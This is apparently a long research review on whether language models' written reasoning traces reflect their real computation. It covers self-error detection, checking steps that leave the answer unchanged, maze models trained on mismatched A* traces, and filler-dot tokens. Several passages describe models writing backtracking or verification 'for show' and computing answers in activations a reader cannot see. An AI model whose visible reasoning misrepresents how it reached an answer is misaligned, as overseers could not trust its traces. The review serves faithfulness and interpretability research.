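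A second study, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), tested whether this signal helps the model find mistakes. Gemma answered 75.5 per cent of the trivia questions correctly. When it was shown its answers again and asked to judge them, it accepted 98 per cent of the correct ones but also 68 per cent of the wrong ones. About five in six of the answers it rejected were wrong.

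To test the signal's role, the researchers scrambled the answer's tokens until the model could hardly detect errors. Restoring the original activation at the line break brought back about 74 per cent of that ability. At some later positions, a probe could predict the verdict equally well, but restoring those activations had no effect. A position can therefore hold information that predicts the verdict without affecting it. Removing only the line-break activation did not impair error detection, apparently because the answer's last token carries the same signal.

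Unlike the Countdown check, this check has no target in the prompt to compare the answer with, so it must draw on what the model has learned. It is better at raising doubt than at finding the right answer. Gemma changed 97 per cent of the wrong answers it rejected, but only about a third of the new answers were correct. The researchers suggest that reasoning models use the same signal to decide when to backtrack. They did not test this, but it would be consistent with the confidence direction that Cheng and colleagues found.

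### How often models catch their own errors

Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers supplied than at rejecting its own, even when the supplied answers were plausible. One reason may be that a model's own errors are the ones it finds most convincing. To remove this difference, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own response, and measured

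$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the model's response})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

A model's blind spot is the proportional drop in its correction rate when an error is in its own response instead of the user's message. For example, a model that corrects 80 per cent of the user's errors but only 28 per cent of the same errors in its own response has a blind spot of 65 per cent. The average for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5 per cent. Some corrected "The answer is 3" as an answer to 1 + 1 when it came from the user, but not when it was in their own response.

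Lack of knowledge cannot explain this gap. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, since typical examples for ordinary chat models contain no words that introduce a correction, while those for reasoning models often contain dozens. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of whose error it is from the effect of where it appears, because an error in the user's message also gives the model a new turn to respond in.

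Models have much more trouble catching errors they make themselves. When Tsui moved such errors into the user's message, models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in reasoning models. The researchers inserted mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into traces on school word problems. In 55 to 78 per cent of cases, distilled R1 models carried the mistake to the end of the trace but then gave the correct final answer. This pattern persisted when the question was hidden, so the models were not simply solving the problem again from the start. Phan and colleagues infer that the models detect the error without writing about it.

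Models rarely recovered from natural errors. Phan and colleagues report that at most 1.9 per cent of ordinary runs had a wrong trace and a correct answer, but most ordinary traces were correct. Their figures imply that the models recovered from about 5 to 11 per cent of the wrong traces on school problems. An inserted error is usually in a problem the model can solve, whereas a natural error often occurs where the model's knowledge or method fails, and the same weakness can then affect the check.

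## Written checks that do and do not change the answer

A person reading a trace can see only the words of a check, not the activations behind it. The best-known written check comes from the first DeepSeek-R1 preprint, released in January 2025. While solving an equation with nested square roots, a version of R1-Zero from partway through training stopped, wrote "an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps. DeepSeek's researchers presented this as a sign that reinforcement learning alone can lead a model to rethink its approach.

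But models can write such phrases without that training. Gandhi and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both found verification and backtracking in Qwen base models before any reinforcement learning. *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, a pilot study cited in *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), argued that this kind of reflection is often superficial and doesn't improve the result. The phrase alone is therefore weak evidence of a new ability, and an answer that depends on the check would be better evidence.

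### Altering a step to see whether the answer moves

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measure how much the final answer depends on each step of a trace. They cut the trace off after a step, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability of the answer the model gave after the full trace. Then they shift the numbers in the step by up to 3 and record the probability again. If a step has no numbers, they delete it instead.

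This test alone would underrate checks. If a derivation and a check both lead to 28, the model can still get 28 from the derivation after someone corrupts the check. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeat the comparison after altering the numbers in all the earlier steps, so that the check has to support the answer without them. A step's score is the average size of the two effects:

$$\text{score}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(a \mid C, s) - P(a \mid C, s')\big| + \big|P(a \mid C', s) - P(a \mid C', s')\big|\Big)$$

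Here $a$ is the answer, $s$ is the step, $C$ is the text before it, and a prime marks an altered version. Suppose altering a check lowers the probability of the answer from 0.98 to 0.97 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.60 to 0.10 when they are corrupted. The score is then 0.255, and nearly all of it comes from the second comparison.

Most steps score far lower. In traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on competition problems, the average score was about 0.03, and only 6.4 per cent of steps scored above 0.3. Zhao and colleagues call steps with minimal effect "decorative". On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60 per cent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, and so did about 35 per cent of those written by Kimi-K2.6, which has a trillion parameters. Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations.

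In a post about the first version of the study, Zhao, Sun and colleagues report that about 12 per cent of self-checking steps by the distilled Qwen model scored below 0.005, as did 21 per cent of those by a small Nemotron model. Most checking steps therefore had a measurable effect, but 0.005 is a low threshold. A step can exceed it by changing the probability by just over one percentage point in one of the two comparisons.

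A low score can also come from the way the test works. In one example, a model simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot *x* and then checks the result. Altering the check changed the probability of the answer by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether or not the earlier steps were altered too. But the answer contains no numbers, so shifting the numbers in the earlier steps leaves "cot *x*" in the text for the model to copy. The near-zero score shows that the model didn't need the check to produce the answer, but not what it would have done if the check had come out differently.

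A further experiment does show models failing to use checks that contain enough information to correct the answer. Zhao and colleagues took low-scoring checks that were correct, corrupted the steps before them, and kept the cases where the model then gave a wrong answer. They computed a steering vector from the difference between high-scoring and zero-scoring steps, and added it to the activations of the check. At the best layer, this corrected about 51 per cent of the answers. Because every case began with a wrong answer, the test could not measure how often steering would make a right answer wrong.

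Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when it had to answer from a trace without the lowest-scoring half of its steps, whereas removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered its accuracy. Zhao and colleagues also trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 300 of its own shortened traces. On the mathematics problems, its accuracy stayed at 88 per cent while its average trace fell from 732 to 488 tokens, a cut of one third, although the abstract gives 66 per cent.

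### Answers that rarely change after they appear

Kang and colleagues studied what happens to an answer after a model writes it. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, on five sets of mathematics problems, and had a language model mark every line that offered an answer. Human readers accepted 94 per cent of a sample of 426 marked answers. The researchers call the text between two consecutive answers a reflection, and classify it by whether each answer is right.

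In more than 90 per cent of reflections, the model kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. Usually, fewer than 2 per cent of reflections corrected a wrong answer. Text after the first answer made up 16.8 to 47.8 per cent of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Cheng and colleagues' models likewise tended to propose the same answer several times before stopping.

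This method misses any check that comes before the first complete answer. In the traces that *ReasoningFlow* analysed, checks of intermediate steps outnumbered checks of a final answer by about three to one. If a model corrected a sum halfway through its working, the method would credit the first answer rather than the check.

The same limit applies to a result about training. Kang and colleagues took traces in which the correct answer appeared more than six times and cut them off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then trained two ordinary chat models on each version, using the same total number of tokens. Models trained on traces cut after the sixth answer were 4.05 points more accurate than models trained on traces cut after the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for 0.3. Reinforcement learning had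 a similar effect on two other models. Their first answers improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, and what followed contributed at most 0.3 points to the gain.

Training on examples of successful correction didn't teach models to correct wrong answers either. Kang and colleagues varied the share of training traces in which a right answer replaces a wrong one, from none to all. In every version, the chance that a right answer would follow a wrong one stayed between about 4 and 6 per cent. The models evidently learned something from the long traces other than how to recover from a wrong answer.

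Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested whether models settle on an answer before they write it. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one mostly testing recall of knowledge and the other testing graduate-level science. At each point in a trace, they used a probe to predict the final answer from the activations so far. They also interrupted the model and made it answer, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the model had committed to an option in the text up to that point.

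On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before Gemini could find a committed answer in the text. Asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed above 90 per cent. On the science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, so the model seems to have worked out those answers while writing.

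Boppana and colleagues also asked whether models backtrack for show. They split R1's 522 traces on recall questions into 215 in which the probe's confidence never fell below 90 per cent and 307 in which it did. Gemini labelled the steps in which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0 per cent of steps in the confident traces and 4.5 per cent in the rest.

The figures show that such steps are about twice as common where the model is less certain, which is weaker than the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in confidence. Even when R1 was confident, its traces contained backtracking, reconsideration or a sudden realisation about once every fifty steps. The timing was not consistent either. In R1's answers to recall questions, reconsideration was twice as common just after a shift in the probe's prediction. For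 GPT-OSS, the words tended to come before the shift. Both patterns changed with the size of the window the researchers used.

### Single sentences that redirect a trace

All these studies find that much of the text after an answer has little effect on it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, examined the part of the trace where the answer can still change. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solves between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. They left out everything after the point where the model would give the same answer in more than 98 per cent of attempts.

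For each sentence $S$, they let the model continue 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it. From the second group, they kept the continuations in which the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning, and compared the final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A \mid \text{a different sentence}) \,\|\, p(A \mid S)\big)$$

Here $p(A)$ is the distribution of final answers, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two distributions differ, with 0 meaning they are identical. Sentences that state a plan or express uncertainty (including backtracking) had larger effects than sentences that recall a fact or carry out a calculation.

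One problem asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model began working towards 20. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. Over sentences 6 to 12, the share of continuations that reached the correct answer fell steadily. In sentence 13, the model began converting the number to decimal instead, and the share rose sharply. It got 419,430, calculated that this needs 19 binary digits, wrote that this conflicted with 20, and rechecked both conversions. It wrote that leading zeros don't count only after these checks.

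Forcing the model to answer straight after sentence 13 would have missed that sentence's importance, because the model had planned the conversion but not yet done it, and its forced answers were still wrong. Across all the traces, calculations looked most important when measured by forced answers, while resampling gave more weight to the sentences that led the model to do those calculations. Zhao and colleagues' score also relies on forced answers, so it too may undervalue a sentence such as "let me convert this to decimal", which matters because of what the model writes next.

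The evidence is narrow, since it comes from 20 traces by a single distilled model. The uncertainty category also includes plain expressions of confusion, so the result isn't about backtracking alone. But in the binary problem, a second method supports the view that the model really checked its answer. Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to sentence 12, where it proposes checking its first answer, and this strongly affected the later sentences where it notes and explains the conflict.

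### Doubt after an inserted error

Another way to test a model's checking is to insert an error and see whether the model finds it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did this with nine reasoning models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine could solve. They cut a model's own correct trace at one of five points, made one of seven changes, and let the model continue eight times. The changes included a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and a paraphrase of everything so far.

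In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a result 12 less than nine times that number. (The number is 64, since nine times 64 is 576, and 564 is 12 less.) The researchers inserted the false claim that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the same number with a 5 in front. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B continued with "Wait, no, that's not quite right", returned to the wording of the problem and set up the correct equation. Most models recovered from nearly all such changes, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst.

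A language model labelled each of the 20 sentences after a change as expressing doubt or not. In undisturbed traces, about 15 per cent of sentences expressed doubt. The rate rose sharply after an inserted error or irrelevant text and returned to normal within about five sentences. The rate was slightly higher in traces that reached the right answer than in traces that did not. Paraphrasing lowered the rate to about 8 per cent and reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change.

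Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is a central mechanism of recovery. The order of events fits this, but their follow-up test supports it only modestly. When they added "Wait" after each change on the logic problems, recovery from a wrong step or a false fact improved by about one percentage point or less. Most models recovered without it, so there was little room for improvement. When the change was the start of an unrelated trace, "Wait" improved recovery by 7 to 21 points, presumably because it interrupted the digression.

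Models also use these words when there is no error. They expressed a little more doubt even after a correct step written by another model, and in one case continued "Wait, actually, that's correct". The distilled models that Phan and colleagues studied often reached the right answer after an inserted mistake without correcting it in writing. Recovery seems to depend more on which model continues the trace than on the text it continues from. When QwQ-32B took over disturbed traces from weaker models, it recovered in 97 to 98 per cent of cases, while the smallest model recovered in about 67 per cent when it took over from stronger ones.

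### Ten checks and one error

These results are compatible because most checks in ordinary traces follow an answer that is already right. Suppose two models each answer ten problems, get one wrong, and write a check after every answer. The first model recomputes each answer and corrects any error. The second writes "let me verify this, yes, that's correct" whatever the answer is.

| Test | Model that recomputes | Model that only writes the phrase |
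|---|---|---|
| Checks that confirm the existing answer | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Final answers that change if someone deletes the check | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Inserted wrong answers that the model corrects | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The two models' ordinary traces look almost the same. A researcher who counts confirmations or deletes checks would conclude that at least nine in ten checks are useless in both models, even though one model performs a real test every time. Inserting an error into the traces fully distinguishes the two models.

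Deleting text from a trace measures whether the answer depends on that text, given the rest of the trace. This is the right test for shortening traces, but it doesn't distinguish a real check that wasn't needed from text that only looks like a check. Inserting an error measures whether the model can respond to that kind of error. This comes closer to what people mean by verification, but it doesn't show how often the model makes such errors or catches its own.

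Resampling measures how much a sentence changes the likely outcome of the trace. Suppose the first model reaches its one wrong answer and starts its check with "let me recompute". If nearly every other continuation would also lead to a recomputation, the sentence gets a low score, even though the check corrects the answer. If only half would, the score is high. A sentence can therefore score low either because the check is useless or because the model would almost certainly have checked without it.

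Real models fall between the two in the table, because they miss many of their own errors. Kang and colleagues' early-stopping experiments give a rough estimate of where. They trained a small detector to end Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first answer, then compared the accuracy with that of the full trace. The last column divides the full trace's gain in accuracy by the share of problems that were wrong at the first answer.

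| Problem set | Correct at first answer | Correct after full trace | Wrong first answers put right (net) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 54% |
| AMC | 90.0% | 93.0% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 17% |
| Olympiad Bench | 76.9% | 80.2% | 14% |

These shares are approximate, since the detector may sometimes have stopped a trace before its real first answer. Still, they are much larger than a gain of 3 to 6 points suggests. Further reasoning corrected about half of the wrong answers on the easiest set and about one in six on the hardest sets. Injection studies use problems that the model can solve, so they overstate how well models handle hard ones.

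A model may also fail to check a wrong choice because it is confident in it. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, trained small models to write the correct path through branching graphs, without any record of the search that found it. By the end of training, the models were highly confident in the branch they chose at the fork, whether it was right or wrong. If low confidence helps trigger backtracking, as Cheng and colleagues' steering results suggest, such a model would have little to prompt it to return to the fork.

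### When more checking accompanies worse answers

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) found that traces with more checking were right less often in most of the ten reasoning models they tested, even if checks sometimes correct an answer. Each model produced 16 traces per question for 300 questions from American mathematics competitions and 198 graduate-level science questions. Llama 4 Maverick labelled each passage as progress if it produced something that later steps needed, or as review if it checked, restated or withdrew earlier material. Its labels agreed with human ones 90 per cent of the time.

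Models review more and make more errors on hard questions, so Feng and colleagues compared each trace only with others by the same model on the same question. In most models, traces with a larger share of review were less accurate. This pattern was most consistent on harder mathematics problems. Results were mixed on easier ones, where some DeepSeek models did better with more review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mathematics traces, though, were more often right when they contained more review.

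The comparison rules out the difficulty of the question as an explanation, but a trace that goes wrong early could still lead to both more review and a wrong answer. To look for such a cause, Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 draw each trace as a graph and mark the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. The share of abandoned steps predicted errors in all ten models and on both sets of questions. Neither the length of the trace nor the amount of review predicted errors in every case.

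Two experiments suggest that failed attempts help cause wrong answers rather than just accompany them. Feng and colleagues generated 64 traces for each problem and picked the one with the smallest share of abandoned steps, which raised accuracy on one competition by up to 10 per cent. Selecting for less review helped less. Because selection may only have found the attempts that went smoothly, the second experiment is more direct. The researchers cut failed branches out of traces that had led to wrong answers and let the model continue, and accuracy improved substantially.

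When a language model backtracks, the failed attempt stays in the text, and the second result suggests that it still influences what the model writes next. More backtracking can therefore accompany worse answers, even when the model is right to turn back each time.

### Guessing which sentence mattered

Some checks change the answer and others don't, so a reader would want to tell them apart. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested a related skill in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They took traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on simple school word problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence on it.

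Eighty people with university degrees then read 50 such later sentences and, for each, tried to pick the one sentence out of four earlier ones that had influenced it. They were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and nobody scored above 48 per cent. Neither a scientific education nor experience with AI made a significant difference. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the majority was right only 40 per cent of the time.

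In one question, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters". The correct choice is the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Without it, the model started on a plan at that point instead of restating the length. Deleting the more obvious choice, an earlier sentence that states the length of the sprints, made no difference, presumably because the model could still read the length in the problem.

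The test therefore measures influence on what the model writes next, which may have nothing to do with the answer. Both models solved all of these problems, and restating a fact one sentence later changes nothing important. People might be better at spotting which check corrected an error, since a correction visibly changes the answer. A check that confirms an answer would be harder to judge, because a real recomputation and an empty phrase can read the same.

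Accuracy also depended on the model. Participants correctly picked the influential sentence 38 per cent of the time on R1's traces and 21 per cent on Qwen3's, which is below chance. A reader's sense of how the sentences in one model's trace are connected may therefore not apply to another's.

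## Maze solvers trained on correct and wrong search traces

No program can check every step of an English trace, because a sentence such as "let me try another way" has no exact meaning. A group at Arizona State University avoided this problem by training models to write out the steps of a known search algorithm. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used these models to test whether a trace has to be correct to be useful.

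### A search that a program can check

The algorithm is A* (pronounced "A star"), which finds a shortest path from a start to a goal. It keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet examined, and a closed list of cells it has examined. Each cell has a score

$$f = g + h$$

where $g$ is the number of steps from the start and $h$ is an estimate of the steps left. Here $h$ is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A* repeatedly closes the open cell with the lowest score and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list.

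An example maze is a three-by-three grid with the start at (0,0) in the bottom left corner, the goal at (2,0) and a wall between them at (1,0).

| Cell closed | Cells created, with $g + h$ | Open list afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,1): 1 + 3 | (0,1) |
| (0,1) | (1,1): 2 + 2; (0,2): 2 + 4 | (1,1), (0,2) |
| (1,1) | (2,1): 3 + 1; (1,2): 3 + 3 | (2,1), (0,2), (1,2) |
| (2,1) | (2,0): 4 + 0; (2,2): 4 + 2 | (2,0), (0,2), (1,2), (2,2) |
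| (2,0) | Goal reached | |

The path goes up, right, right and down. If a route becomes too long, A* can return to an older cell on the open list, so its traces contain a form of backtracking.

In a trace, the second row of the table becomes "close 0 1 c1 c3", "create 1 1 c2 c2" and "create 0 2 c2 c4". A checking program replays these actions on its own two lists. It rejects a trace that creates a wall cell, closes a cell that isn't on the open list, or leads to a different path from the one the model gives. For example, closing (2,2) in the third row would be an error because the search has not reached that cell. The checker does not require the path to be the shortest.

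### Correct paths with faulty traces

Valmeekam and colleagues trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells. One model learned from mazes made by Wilson's algorithm, which have no loops, so only one route connects any two cells. Another learned from grids with randomly placed walls.

The first model solved 79.9 per cent of new Wilson mazes, and 97.7 per cent of those correct paths came with a valid trace. The second model solved 56.2 per cent of new mazes of the kind it was trained on, with valid traces for 81.1 per cent of the correct paths. Valmeekam and colleagues call the relation between traces and paths loose, since a model that had learned the algorithm should always write a valid trace before a correct path. "Loose" is too strong for the first model's results on familiar Wilson mazes, where nearly all correct paths had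 valid traces.

The relation between correct paths and valid traces weakens on harder mazes. Another model learned from 50,000 mazes for which A* produces traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 87.9 per cent of its correct paths had valid traces, compared with only 51.8 per cent on mazes that take 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. Longer traces should fail more often because one bad action makes a whole trace invalid, but if errors were equally likely at every token, the extra length would lower the figure only to about 78 per cent.

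### Traces from another maze

The main experiment shuffled the traces among the training mazes, so each example had a maze, the A* trace for an unrelated maze, and the correct path for the first maze. The table gives the percentage of test mazes solved. Depth-first mazes have long corridors and no loops, and drunkard's-walk mazes look like caves with open chambers.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
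|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did about as well as the others on Wilson mazes and far better on caves and random walls. The advantage on random walls remained when the researchers retrained those models from a different starting point.

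In a smaller experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, models trained on a mixture of correct and swapped traces did worse than models trained on either kind alone. Models with a quarter, a half and three quarters of their traces swapped solved 64.7, 61.8 and 60.0 per cent of mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistent traces matter more than correct ones. The mixed models may also have done worse because the two kinds of trace require different methods, and a mixture gives the model fewer examples of each. A model with correct traces can copy the path out of its trace, whereas a model with swapped traces has to get it from the maze.

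Reinforcement learning on 10,000 further mazes raised accuracy without reliably improving the traces. The random-wall model trained on correct traces rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent accuracy on random-wall mazes, but the share of its correct paths that had valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. For the Wilson model trained on correct traces, that share stayed at 97 to 98 per cent. The Wilson model trained on swapped traces reached 99.5 per cent accuracy and still wrote no valid traces. Such training, like R1-Zero's, normally does not score the content of the trace.

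Trace length can also be misleading. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, gave a Wilson-trained model 100 grids without walls. It solved five, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit. Valmeekam and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between the length of the model's trace and the length of the A* trace on Wilson mazes, but only 0.02 on mazes with random walls. In these models, length reflects difficulty only on the kind of maze they were trained on. This doesn't refute de Varda and colleagues' finding that trace length matches human effort, because their reasoning models had learned from a far wider range of problems.

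### What follows from the swapped traces

A trace can help a model even if it doesn't show the search the model actually did. The models trained on swapped traces wrote long, plausible searches that included returns to earlier cells, but those searches were for other mazes. The returns can be called backtracking in the text, but they aren't how the model found its path.

A model trained on correct traces may still use the traces it writes. Across five kinds of test maze, 42.6 per cent of the Wilson model's responses had no error, and another 8.2 per cent had a trace that obeyed the rules but a path that didn't match it. So when the trace obeyed the rules, the path matched it about five times in six. The model may have read the path from the trace or found the same path another way. Telling these apart would require altering the trace and seeing whether the path changes.

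The results also may not extend to large pretrained models. The maze models had a vocabulary of 944 tokens and were trained to imitate one rigid format, whether or not it was useful. Valmeekam and colleagues partly address this objection by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with A* traces written in English sentences.

| Fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
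|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Paths only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

They regard this as largely consistent with their other results, because swapped traces raised accuracy far above that of the original model. But training on paths alone raised it almost as much. Correct traces beat swapped ones on every kind of maze, by 23 points on depth-first mazes. On Wilson and depth-first mazes, whenever the model trained on correct traces found a correct path, its trace was also valid. The pretrained model could evidently solve Wilson mazes without a trace, which makes them a poor test of whether the content of a trace matters. The researchers suggest that its earlier training may have included similar problems.

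Valmeekam and colleagues claim only that intermediate text need not have a meaning readers can interpret. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly against using human terms.

### Wrong steps in the training of language models

The same objection applies to a related experiment on answering questions from a text. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned small language models on short traces that name the type of question and quote the relevant fact. A second version of the training data had the wrong type and the wrong fact but the right answer. One question was where a man worked while he was also at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. A model trained on wrong traces cited a job he held in February 1959, then correctly answered "History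 Museum of Armenia".

On these questions about overlapping dates, Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.9 per cent after training on wrong traces, 52.9 after correct ones and 60.3 with no traces. The larger Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.3 per cent after wrong traces, 82.0 after correct ones and 82.9 with none. Correct traces didn't raise either model's score, so there was little benefit for wrong traces to reduce. Correct traces did help Qwen3-1.7B on a set of web search questions, raising its score from 3.4 per cent to 26.3, while wrong traces raised it only to 20.3.

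Long mathematical traces are a harder test. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) altered about 4,600 traces from a reasoning model in various ways, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. The table gives the fine-tuned model's average score on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7 |
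| Unaltered | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |

The model learned nearly as much from traces with wrong answers or without the usual words of doubt as it did from intact ones, but it learned nothing useful from traces with their steps out of order. The paper's title goes too far in claiming that structure matters and content doesn't, because even the traces with 70 per cent of their digits randomised kept their words and the rest of their digits.

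*Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that traces written by a language model can be better training material than correct human solutions, even when the traces end in wrong answers. It gives two reasons: many of the intermediate steps are right, and the text is closer to what the trained model would write itself. Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown traces with wrong answers may have worked as training data for similar reasons.

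Training on wrong steps that lead to wrong answers clearly lowers accuracy, but reinforcement learning can reverse the loss. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, inserted errors into school word problems and carried them through the later steps. They then fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on 361 versions of the data. As the share of corrupted examples rose to 100 per cent, average accuracy fell from 43.6 to 13.8 per cent. Many versions also taught wrong final answers, so wrong steps alone may not account for the whole fall. Reinforcement learning on the original problems then raised accuracy to about 60 per cent, however corrupted the earlier data had been.

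Fine-tuning on eight three-line examples with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, prepared the model for reinforcement learning even better. It then reached 69.3 per cent, compared with 60.7 per cent after fine-tuning on the full set of correct solutions and 35.0 per cent with no fine-tuning. The eight examples can't have taught the model arithmetic, so they must have helped by showing it a format.

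### Dots in place of a trace

A trace with the wrong content could still help by letting the model do more computation before it answers. Each extra token adds a position at which every layer can process the question again. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested this by replacing the trace with a row of dots.

One task asks whether any three items in a list add up to zero when you add each digit position separately and keep only the last digit of each sum. The list 01, 10, 73, 27 passes because 73 + 27 gives 90, and adding 10 gives 00. This list has six pairs, so six dots can each hold the sum of one pair, and a later layer can check for a third item that brings a sum to zero. A transformer with 34 million parameters solved such problems perfectly with dots and failed on the longer ones without them.

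The model learned to use the dots only when some of its training examples wrote out all the pair sums. It did not learn this from examples in which later steps depended on earlier results. Dots let a model do many computations at once, but unlike written results, they don't let it carry out a longer chain of dependent steps than its layers allow.

Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from dots, but some later models do gain from filler tokens. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition problems without any working. Counting from 1 to 300 before the answer raised its score from 45 to 51 per cent. With a normal trace, it solved 90.6 per cent, so extra tokens alone explain only a small part of the trace's benefit on these problems.

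*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found a larger gain on small systems of equations, where filler dots raised DeepSeek V3's score from 31 to 61 per cent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36. The researchers then applied the logit lens to DeepSeek V3. With dots, the intermediate values appeared across the layers in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but they were spread over the positions of the dots. With written working, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. When the researchers copied the activations at the dots from one problem to another, the answer changed in 35 per cent of cases, but it became the other problem's answer in only 6 per cent.

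The maze models may use swapped traces in a similar way. Saparov and colleagues' transformers searched graphs by working on all nodes at once, and extra positions could help with that sort of search. Alternatively, predicting A* traces in training may teach a model about grids in general, whether or not it later uses the text. Testing these models with dots in place of the trace would help separate the two explanations.

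### When later steps need earlier results

Swapped traces should fail on problems whose steps form a chain too long for the network's layers. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), some of them members of the Arizona State group, tested this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* with artificial school mathematics problems. One problem states that each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut), that the number of manatees in a salt marsh is 3 more than that, and that each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. It asks for the number of organs in the marsh. The model has to find the number of manatees (21), then the number of glands per manatee (also 21), add the 18 ilea, and multiply the sum by the number of manatees. All arithmetic wraps around at 23, so the sum of 39 becomes 16 and the answer is 14.

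The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |

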